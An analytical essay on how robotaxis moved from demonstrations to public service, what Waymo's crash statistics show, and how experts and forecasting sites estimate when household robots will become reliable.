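Warehouse robots work among staff who choose the objects and pick up whatever falls. Robotaxis have gone further, carrying paying passengers on public streets with nobody at the wheel. Of all robots, they have come closest to moving from good demonstrations to unsupervised public service, although they still operate in few places and sometimes need human help.

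### From the first demonstrations to paying passengers

Cars drove themselves in demonstrations decades before anyone could hire one. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Brooks thinks people began to see the idea as practical only in 2007, with the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google began its project in 2009. In 2012, Brooks rode in one of its cars onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office.

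Understanding AI recounts the promises that followed. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy never needed a licence. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

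Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a US road-safety institute. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Urmson's date was therefore nearly right in Phoenix but wrong almost everywhere else. Waymo now operates in 11 cities, but nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car.

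Waymo grew much faster once its service worked. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. But Brooks reports that its cars stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. An operator can keep its error rate down by avoiding difficult settings, much as Amazon's staff keep unsuitable products away from the stowing robot.

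People also still help the cars. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken signal, and gig workers who go out to a stuck car. Brooks adds that a gig worker earns around $20 for a small job such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

This arrangement failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that waiting cars blocked junctions. The earlier estimate of one helper for up to 20 robots depends on failures coming at random times. If all 20 ask at once and each fix takes three minutes, the last robot waits 57 minutes for help.

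### The crash record

By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. The human injury rate is adjusted upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's crash record for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers first removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

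ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment. A comparison with new cars would probably narrow the gap, but there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on these streets.

How long each tenfold improvement took is much harder to say, because no data series counts the same kind of error on the same kind of road from the early tests to today's service. The nearest substitute combines three sets of figures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the record of Google's test cars. *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (techyes, 2023) covers Waymo's first 7 million driverless miles, and Waymo's current figures cover all its driverless miles to June 2026.

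| Driving | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cars with trained operators, 2009–2015 | 1.3 million | 2 | 1.5 |
| First driverless miles, to 2023 | 7.1 million | 3 | 0.42 |
| All driverless miles, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 182 | 0.67 |

The table shows no tenfold drop in the crash rate. The counts in the first two rows are so small that the true rates could lie between 0.2 and 5.6 for the test cars and between 0.1 and 1.2 for the first driverless miles. The test cars also had operators who could brake before a crash, so their record reflects the car and the person together. After 2023, Waymo added cities and changed its methods, and the human benchmark rose from 2.78 to 3.77. Waymo's rate went from 85% below the benchmark to 82% below it.

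Between the last two rows, the cars' total experience grew 38-fold. In the rare-case model with s = 2, that should have cut the error rate to about a sixth. But the crash rate is a poor measure of the car's own errors, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Better software can do little to stop another driver from hitting a waiting robotaxi from behind, so other drivers' errors help limit how far the crash rate can fall.

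Waymo's reported reduction in serious injuries compared with human drivers rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and is now 95%. This apparent progress reflects a count that stayed at about three crashes while the number human drivers would have had over the same distance grew. The latest count may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

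Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report disengagements, when the safety driver takes over or the software gives up control, but the count is an unreliable measure of progress. A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, many takeovers prevent nothing worse than an awkward turn, and a company can improve its figure by testing on quieter roads. Above all, the count stops when the safety driver leaves the car, which is when the last errors begin to matter most. Remote help then takes the driver's place. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key measure because it will determine whether robotaxis make a profit, but Waymo's crash figures don't include it. The public record is therefore not enough to test Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work.

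### How testing grows with the rarity of the event

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. If the cars never fail, the 3/n rule gives the answer, with each mile counted as a trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

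Real cars have some failures, so the researchers also calculated the miles needed to show that a car is better than people. Their formula simplifies to

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

Here n is the number of miles, H is the human failure rate per mile, and A is the fraction by which the car's failure rate is lower. The 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

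| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles. Small improvements are even harder to prove, because halving the size of the improvement quadruples the miles needed. Showing that a car causes 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles. Large improvements are easier to show. At the benchmark rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes in Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo had three.

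Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before releasing them. Waymo's experience supports this, since it opened its Phoenix service in 2020 and published *First million rider-only miles* in February 2023, so most of the statistical evidence came from the service itself. The fleet now covers over 4 million miles a week and has almost reached 275 million miles, the requirement if no deaths occur. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and Waymo's public comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Each software update also changes how the cars drive, so miles from an older version are weaker evidence about the current one.

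The same calculation applies to a household robot's rarest and most harmful errors. Showing that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which one robot could make in three days at 1,000 attempts a day. Showing that it seriously injures someone less than once in ten million attempts takes 30 million attempts without a serious injury, which would take 100 robots 300 days at the same rate. Developers can therefore measure common errors, such as dropping a sock, before they sell a robot, but they may not learn the rate of serious accidents until customers use the robots at home.

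### Whether manipulation is where driving was in 2015

Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, and her colleague David Watkins write of today's manipulation research that "it feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars" (quoted in Understanding AI). At that time, dozens of start-ups had impressive demonstrations, and a full solution seemed a few years away. Tellex and Watkins do think there has been a real breakthrough, since problems that looked almost impossible five years ago, such as folding a shirt, are now routine. If manipulation followed the same timeline as self-driving cars, a first limited home service would be about five years away and service in a dozen cities about eleven years away.

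They may be less confident in the method than that date suggests. In *Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field*, Tellex and Watkins (2026) argue that robotics has many partial theories but no agreed one. They describe the current combination of large models, recorded demonstrations and reinforcement learning as a bet that could turn out wrong.

The best reason to expect faster progress is that many household mistakes do little harm. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes this argument in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Patel. He says nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but most parents would let a child wash the dishes without constant supervision, even though dishes can break. A robot that corrects a mistake has finished the job and also learned how to avoid the mistake. A car can rarely do this because its mistakes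 have serious consequences.

Levine also makes the point that Patel put to Karpathy, that robots now start with better perception and common sense than cars had in 2009. Today's models can guess what might happen to someone who walks past a slippery-floor sign, without first having to learn it from a fall. He uses this to argue that 2025 was a better year to start than 2009, not that robotics is easier than driving. His company sells the approach he is defending, but the point about mistakes that do little harm doesn't depend on his word.

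A robot can also meet a lower standard when its mistakes do little harm. Waymo's injury rate works out to one injury crash in about 150,000 ten-mile trips, or roughly five nines. For harmless household errors, three nines per attempt might be enough. In the rare-case model with s = 2, aiming for three nines instead of five cuts the data needed 10,000-fold. But the same robot may need a record closer to a car's when it handles hot pans and knives.

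At present, a person often has to correct the mistakes of a robot that learns in service, since even the simulated policy with the best standard score repaired only about a fifth of its failures. But according to a commentary in Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026), "in the home, another human is not the answer", and acquiring and protecting the data is a larger problem. Useful recordings of a household robot's mistakes can show private rooms such as bedrooms, while a robotaxi's cameras mostly record public streets.

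Manipulation is also harder than driving in ways that its less serious mistakes don't make up for. Levine himself calls it "a much, much harder problem" in some respects. A car should touch nothing except the road, and its software controls only steering, acceleration and braking. A robot hand has to press, slide and squeeze, and the result depends on weight and friction that a camera may not reveal. Understanding AI points out that a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all behave differently when someone picks them up.

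Roads also have lanes, signals and signs, which set the same rules for every driver and make other drivers more predictable. Each home has its own rules, such as which knife must not go in the dishwasher, and they aren't posted where a robot could read them. The cars in a robotaxi fleet also pass the same junctions again and again. Waymo's have driven 82.4 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. A robot in a new home starts with no record of that home.

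### How much one case can support

The length of the delay depends on the dates chosen. The Phoenix service came 33 years after Dickmanns's car, 13 after the Urban Challenge, 11 after the start of Google's project, and 5 after Urmson's forecast. Benjie Holson counts 15 years for Waymo, telling Scientific American that its cars were on the road in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Each period includes more than the work of removing the last errors. Understanding AI also blames legal resistance and the difficulty of buying and maintaining a fleet.

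The history of self-driving cars gives more reason to doubt confident forecasts than to trust any particular schedule. Capable engineers with working cars and plenty of money misjudged how soon the cars would be widespread, and people who forecast household robots from good demonstrations could make the same mistake. The history also shows that a long delay doesn't mean errors have stopped falling for good. We can't tell from it whether each added nine of reliability took more work than the last, because nobody has published the failures and the work behind each one.

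The detailed record also comes from a single company. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was once the leading robotaxi service. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and closed it the following year. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars but could not calculate a crash rate. If Google had closed its project in 2019, after ten years of work, the same history would have looked like evidence that cars need a human driver.

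## Estimates of when robots will do housework as well as people

Published estimates for household robots range from about 2030 to several decades from now. Forecasters disagree about how quickly error rates will fall, and many of them also have different robots in mind. A robot that folds towels while its owner is at work could arrive years before one that replaces a housekeeper.

### Four targets that forecasts mix together

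The easiest target is a robot that is useful with remote help, and companies have nearly reached it. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that 1X takes preorders for its humanoid Neo at $20,000, or $499 a month, though the robot "still needs help". Tau Robotics began paid cleaning visits in San Francisco in August 2026, according to Live Science's *Have your say*. A company can offer such a service at almost any error rate if remote operators are cheap enough and failures do little damage.

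Unattended laundry and tidying is a harder target. It corresponds to Epoch AI's threshold for a large market for robots priced at about $20,000, which requires more than 90% reliability on laundry and cleaning, the two chores people request most in surveys. A professional cleaner in the United States costs an average of $175 a visit, so a household that replaced weekly visits would save about $9,100 a year and recover the robot's price in a little over two years. The robot could also be five times slower than a person, since it can work while its owner is out. This calculation assumes that the robot replaces everything the cleaner does, including scrubbing the bathroom, and that the household is willing to deal with the one chore in ten that fails.

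Robots may already be reliable enough to fold uniform pieces of cloth. Epoch AI cites a 24-hour run in which a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Household laundry is more varied, but The NESS (2025) suggests that a laundry-only robot might still be cheaper, safer and more reliable than a humanoid. Simpler home robots are already getting cheaper, and Robotic Learning reports that one from the company Weave costs about $8,000.

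The third target is a robot that runs a whole household without help. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence described it in his interview with Patel. The owner asks for dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays and a conversation about the shopping every Monday, and the robot follows those instructions for six months or a year. At 20 chores a day, six months is about 3,600 chores. A robot with a 5% error rate per chore would fail about 180 times in that period, compared with three or four times at a 0.1% error rate.

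The hardest target is to match people in both speed and range of tasks. Elon Musk has suggested that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, will eventually cook, look after the lawn and care for children and elderly people. In some of these jobs, a mistake in a rare situation could have severe consequences, so a low average error rate would not be enough.

Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, has one of the most detailed public definitions of a reliable household robot. Its question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* requires a robot to do at least five complete chores from a list that includes cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets. The results must be at least as good as most people's, but the robot may take up to five times as long. It may fail at no more than 5% of chores, where a failure is any error that a person has to fix for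 the chore to be minimally acceptable. Independent reviews or case studies must document its work in real homes, but it doesn't have to be on sale.

A robot could meet this definition with a 5% error rate, which is 1.3 nines of reliability, and still be well short of human reliability. Few people would keep a housekeeper who needed someone else to step in on one chore in twenty.

### Levine's median of 2030

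In September 2025, Levine gave five years as his median estimate for a robot that can run a house by itself. He was reluctant to name a year, and agreed that "five is a good median" only after Patel had narrowed the range step by step. Shortly before, he had called a single-digit number of years reasonable if researchers were a bit lucky and everything went roughly as planned. That sounds more like a favourable scenario than a median, so the 2030 forecast is less settled than it looks in headlines.

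He argues that the missing pieces don't require profoundly new ideas. Researchers need to combine existing methods, though he acknowledges that this can be just as hard as inventing new ones. He also expects robots to take on more work gradually, as coding assistants did. A robot might start by making coffee and later run the whole coffee shop.

Levine cares most about when robots will become useful enough to work for customers and learn from that work, which he calls the start of a flywheel. He hoped this would happen within one or two years. Patel objected that millions of people already use language models, yet the models have not obviously taught themselves every job. Levine replied that developers already use records of deployed models to improve them, but with people involved in the process. He thinks robots have an advantage because their mistakes are easier to see. Someone who gets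 a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out it was wrong, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, and its owner has a reason to help correct the mistake.

If Levine is right, customers will supply much of the training data, and the total will double faster. But collecting data faster doesn't necessarily change how much is needed for each additional nine of reliability. The T-shirt is also an easy case. A robot that puts a wool jumper in a hot wash may not learn of its mistake until hours later, and its owner may not know which of the day's actions caused the damage.

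When Patel asked Levine what share of physical work robots could do by 2030, Levine declined to give a number. He predicted that robots and people working together would do better than either alone.

### Brooks's dates and the ten-year rule

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. One is about a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

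In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the two product dates were "in real danger", because nobody had yet shown such a robot even in a laboratory. He thinks the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He has some experience with real homes, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. Figure's trials in 30 rented homes came two months later and partly answer his complaint, but they measured success at three chores rather than the ability to get around any home with stairs and clutter.

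A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the robot arrives before the given date, so it would remain correct if the robot never arrived. For dexterous robot hands, Brooks also gives a latest date. He expects them to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and adds "I hope!" after 2040.

Brooks is more pessimistic in his newer predictions, which cover the decade to the end of 2035. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical systems. In 2025, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids will take over manual jobs at human quality and lower prices within decades. Because these statements concern human hands and human jobs, a wheeled robot with simple grippers that reliably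 folded laundry in 2030 would not contradict them.

Brooks also wrote in 2024 that he had "rarely seen" a technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration, as Understanding AI reports. Engineers need that time to find out how a method fails when the robot works by itself.

The date under this rule depends on which demonstration the ten years start from. Physical Intelligence published its results with π0.5 in unfamiliar homes in April 2025, which would put the product in 2035. Counting from Figure's trials gives 2036. If neither counts because the robots failed too often, the ten years haven't started. The rule applies to robots working by themselves, so a service with remote operators can start much sooner.

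Even a finished product takes a long time to spread. Brooks thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption and that hardware takes longer. A forecast of when most families will leave a robot alone with the housework should therefore be much later than a forecast of when the first family can.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, approaches the question through the amount of training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images that large vision-language models have learned from. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

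The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, matching the data used to train language models would take 100,000 years. He uses the figure to illustrate the size of the gap, not as a forecast, because nobody expects the rate to stay constant. Closing a gap of 100,000 to one takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if the data doubles every year and a little over eight if it doubles every six months.

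Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video can fill the gap soon. Simulators work well for walking and flying, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has plenty of videos of people using their hands, but the problem of recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat video is still unsolved.

Goldberg recommends putting robots to work on narrower jobs first and letting them collect data there. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learned models with conventional engineering, whose modules can be tested and repaired separately. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, did this with parcel-sorting machines and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. Its machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out. Goldberg accepts that models trained purely on data will eventually do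 better than this combination. His argument is about how long investors and the public will have to wait for them.

The data has grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings (about 31 years) in November 2025 and half a million hours (about 57 years) in April 2026. If these count as the right kind of data, fewer than 11 more doublings are needed to close the gap. Figure receives video even faster, at 35 minutes per second, or 2,100 years of footage a year. At that rate, it would close the gap in 48 years. But the video shows people, and Goldberg's comparison requires video combined with a robot's own motion commands. Figure's trials suggest that human video is a useful substitute, at least for handling toys, towels and bedding.

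Another reply is that working robots will collect the data themselves. A Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots could gather training data faster than YouTube adds videos, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. Working 16 hours a day, 10,000 robots would take 15 years to record 100,000 years of data. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, although only 23 people had contributed by October 2025. Working the same hours, that many robots would record 100,000 years of data in about 16 days.

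Goldberg points out that this reply is circular. General-purpose robots can't supply the data until they exist, and few families will buy them until they work. Remote operators and narrow first jobs get around the problem, but they supply less varied and therefore less useful data.

The comparison with language models may also exaggerate how much data robots need, because pretrained models already supply much of their perception. Nobody knows how much robot data it takes to learn to handle objects, and a year of reading isn't clearly equivalent to a year of moving objects. The 100,000-year figure shows how small robot datasets were in 2025, but it can't be used to predict when household robots will arrive.

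### Whether better planning would bring the date forward

The newsletter Understanding AI estimated in September 2026 that it would take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome the obstacles facing humanoid robots. That estimate is for robots that can do most of what a human worker can, and several of the obstacles have little to do with rare objects. Physical Intelligence's latest model can store at most 15 minutes of its own work in memory. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, needs about 10 minutes to cool down after working for 5 to 15 minutes. Historically, the purchase price has also been well under half the total cost of putting a robot to work.

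Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects much faster progress. He told The Economist that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, today's AI will be able to combine them into complex tasks. He thinks robots will be able to assemble copies of themselves in less than two years. The article also reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge using a camera view and a robot arm.

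Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, divides the work in a similar way. He wants robotics companies to build skills that take five to ten minutes to perform, and expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning. *Understanding AI* doubts that planning and skills can be separated so neatly, because people often change their plan after learning something partway through a task.

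Planning does seem to be improving without much help from roboticists. When π0.7 failed to work an unfamiliar air fryer, spoken instructions were enough to get it through much of the task. But Gajewski assumes the robot already has reliable skills, and the learning-curve problem is how to get them. Even a perfect planner could not make a 100-step chore dependable if each step still failed 1% of the time. It could choose better ways to recover, but the robot would still have to carry them out. Gajewski is also writing about a robot that assembles copies of itself. It handles a known list of parts, so it faces a much more limited set of situations than a robot in a kitchen.

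Others in the industry are more cautious. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said he wasn't sure the company even believes in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future", according to Longreads. Fortune's *Home robots* reports that in August 2026 the chief executive of a company known for its backflipping robots still thought robots were years away from a "ChatGPT moment". The Economist expects robots to start with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. More than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

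Most of these people have a commercial interest in their answer, so their reasons deserve more weight than the years they name. Levine and Gajewski are building general robots, Goldberg's company combines learning with conventional engineering, and Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels.

### What forecasting platforms expect

Forecasting sites combine many people's estimates and usually state their targets more precisely. These were the figures in 2025:

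| Target | Estimate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, by 2030 | 66% | April 2025 |
| Tesla humanoids available to US consumers | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) | October 2025 |
| General-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns new tasks from video, before 2030 | 45% | November 2025 |
| Reliable and general household robot, Metaculus | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | November 2025 |
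| Reliable and general household robot, before 2030, Manifold | 49% | December 2025 |
| Robot on sale that can safely change a baby's diaper without help | July 2041 | November 2025 |

The laundry estimate comes from Manifold's *By 2030, Humanoid Robots can Fold laundry*. The diaper estimate comes from Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). The other dates and the estimate for robots that learn from video also come from Metaculus. All these estimates predate GEN-1, π0.7 and Figure's trials in 30 homes, so current values may differ.

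The dates get later as the target gets harder. The estimate for a robot that parents can trust with a baby is twelve years later than the one for a Tesla robot that consumers can buy, whatever it can do. Only 53 people answered the household robot question on Metaculus, and only 18 answered the diaper question, so the estimates as a group are better evidence of how much the date depends on the target than of any particular year.

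Manifold's traders were also more optimistic than Metaculus' forecasters about a household robot. If the Metaculus range covers the middle half of the forecasts, as is usual on that site, its forecasters put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at only about 30%. Manifold's estimate of 49% was down from 67% on the same question in January 2025. Robots improved a great deal that year, so the traders had apparently expected even more. One trader said the estimate fell because timelines had lengthened in general.

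### From learning curves to years

A simple calculation shows how much of the disagreement between estimates could come from different targets and how much from different assumptions about the pace of progress. Suppose the amount of useful data doubles every T years and the error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −b.

Each additional nine of reliability requires 10^(1/b) times as much data, which takes log₂(10)/b, or about 3.3/b, doublings. If the data doubles every T years, each nine takes about 3.3 × T/b years.

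These estimates start from Figure's 56% success rate in September 2026, which is an error rate of 44%. Cutting that to 0.1% means dividing it by 440, or adding 2.6 nines. If data doubles every year and b is 0.5, as in the rare-case model with s = 2, this takes about 18 years. If data doubles every six months and b is 1, it takes about four. Data that doubles every year with b = 1 gives the same result as data that doubles every six months with b = 0.5, so the middle column covers both cases.

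| Success rate per chore | Slow: T = 1, b = 0.5 | Middle: T/b = 1 | Fast: T = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, Epoch AI's threshold | 4.3 years (2031) | 2.1 years (2028) | 1.1 years (2027) |
| 95%, Manifold's threshold | 6.3 years (2033) | 3.1 years (2029) | 1.6 years (2028) |
| 99% | 10.9 years (2037) | 5.5 years (2032) | 2.7 years (2029) |
| 99.9% | 17.6 years (2044) | 8.8 years (2035) | 4.4 years (2031) |

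This table is an illustration, not a forecast. Two people could agree completely about the learning curve, yet one could expect household robots in 2029 and the other in 2035 because they have different failure rates in mind. In the middle column, robots fail at one chore in twenty in 2029 and one in a thousand in 2035. The pace of improvement matters just as much, since changing it moves the date for 99.9% success from 2031 to 2044.

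On the same curves, the error rate at Levine's date of September 2030 would be 11% in the slow case, 2.8% in the middle case and 0.17% in the fast case. A robot could run a house for months with only a few failures only in the fast case.

The fast case depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for long. Generalist's data roughly doubled in the five months to April 2026, but keeping up that pace would require collecting data faster and faster, since each doubling takes longer at a constant daily rate. An exponent of 1 is also slightly above the limit in the rare-case model for random experience with an endless list of situations, and well above the 0.58 and 0.68 fitted to all of Lin and colleagues' results.

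In the slow case, with b = 0.5, dividing the error by 440 takes about 194,000 times as much data. Multiplying Generalist's half a million hours by that factor gives 11 million years of recordings, or 110 times Goldberg's gap. Only millions of working robots could supply that much, so the data might stop doubling long before the robot reached 99.9%.

The calculation leaves out several things that would make the wait longer. Figure tested only three chores, and a household involves many more, including cooking. An error floor could stop progress altogether. The calculation also omits worn parts, the time needed to prove that severe accidents are rare, and the years of manufacturing and sales that follow a working design.

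Other things the calculation leaves out could make the wait shorter. If a few common faults cause most of today's failures, fixing them could get robots to 90% or even 95% without waiting for several doublings. Practice on narrow tasks and the changes behind GEN-1 also cut errors much faster than more data alone probably would have. The calculation also makes no allowance for slow chores or harmless failures, which an owner might happily accept.

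### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a 2016 report for AI100, Stanford's long-running study of artificial intelligence, a panel including Stone and Brooks expected new research on manipulation to be usable in the home "perhaps around 2025". The forecast was accurate for research, since π0.5 tidied unfamiliar homes in April 2025, but it would have been far too early for dependable products. The panel also noted that earlier hopes for many new uses of home robots "have not materialized". Robot vacuum cleaners were the one real success, but they could clean only flat areas, and many homes have single steps.

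Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped repeatedly. In April 2024 he expected the robots to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and to start reaching other companies in 2025. Three months later he moved useful work inside Tesla to 2025 and high production for other companies to 2026 (Morris, 2024). Around the start of 2026 he hinted that Optimus would probably come out by the end of 2027, according to *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026). Musk wasn't describing exactly the same release each time, but he pushed back his expected date for robots outside Tesla by about two years in less than two years.

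Rintamaki made a more specific forecast in *The One Nine Thesis*, writing that manipulation could reach human speed and at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world by the end of 2026, and called this "a very provocative claim". With less than three months left, robots have passed 90% on several narrow jobs, but Figure's robot remained far below that in unfamiliar homes. Rintamaki wrote only that it could happen, so even a clear miss would not show that the forecast was wrong.

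Levine's shorter forecast has done better so far. He hoped that something useful would be "out there" within one or two years, and Tau began its cleaning visits 11 months later, which arguably fulfills that hope. But he required a robot good enough to do a job that customers really want done, and nobody has published a success rate for those visits.

Brooks's early dates have also held up, though such predictions can fail only if something happens sooner than he said. He predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. He now considers that date safe because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He scores his own predictions, but he admits that in 2018 he was too optimistic about how much research governments and companies would fund.

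Progress can also be faster than people expect. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of Holson's 15 Humanoid Olympics tasks in three and a half months, which he called "wild". In January 2026 he published a harder set of tasks that includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.
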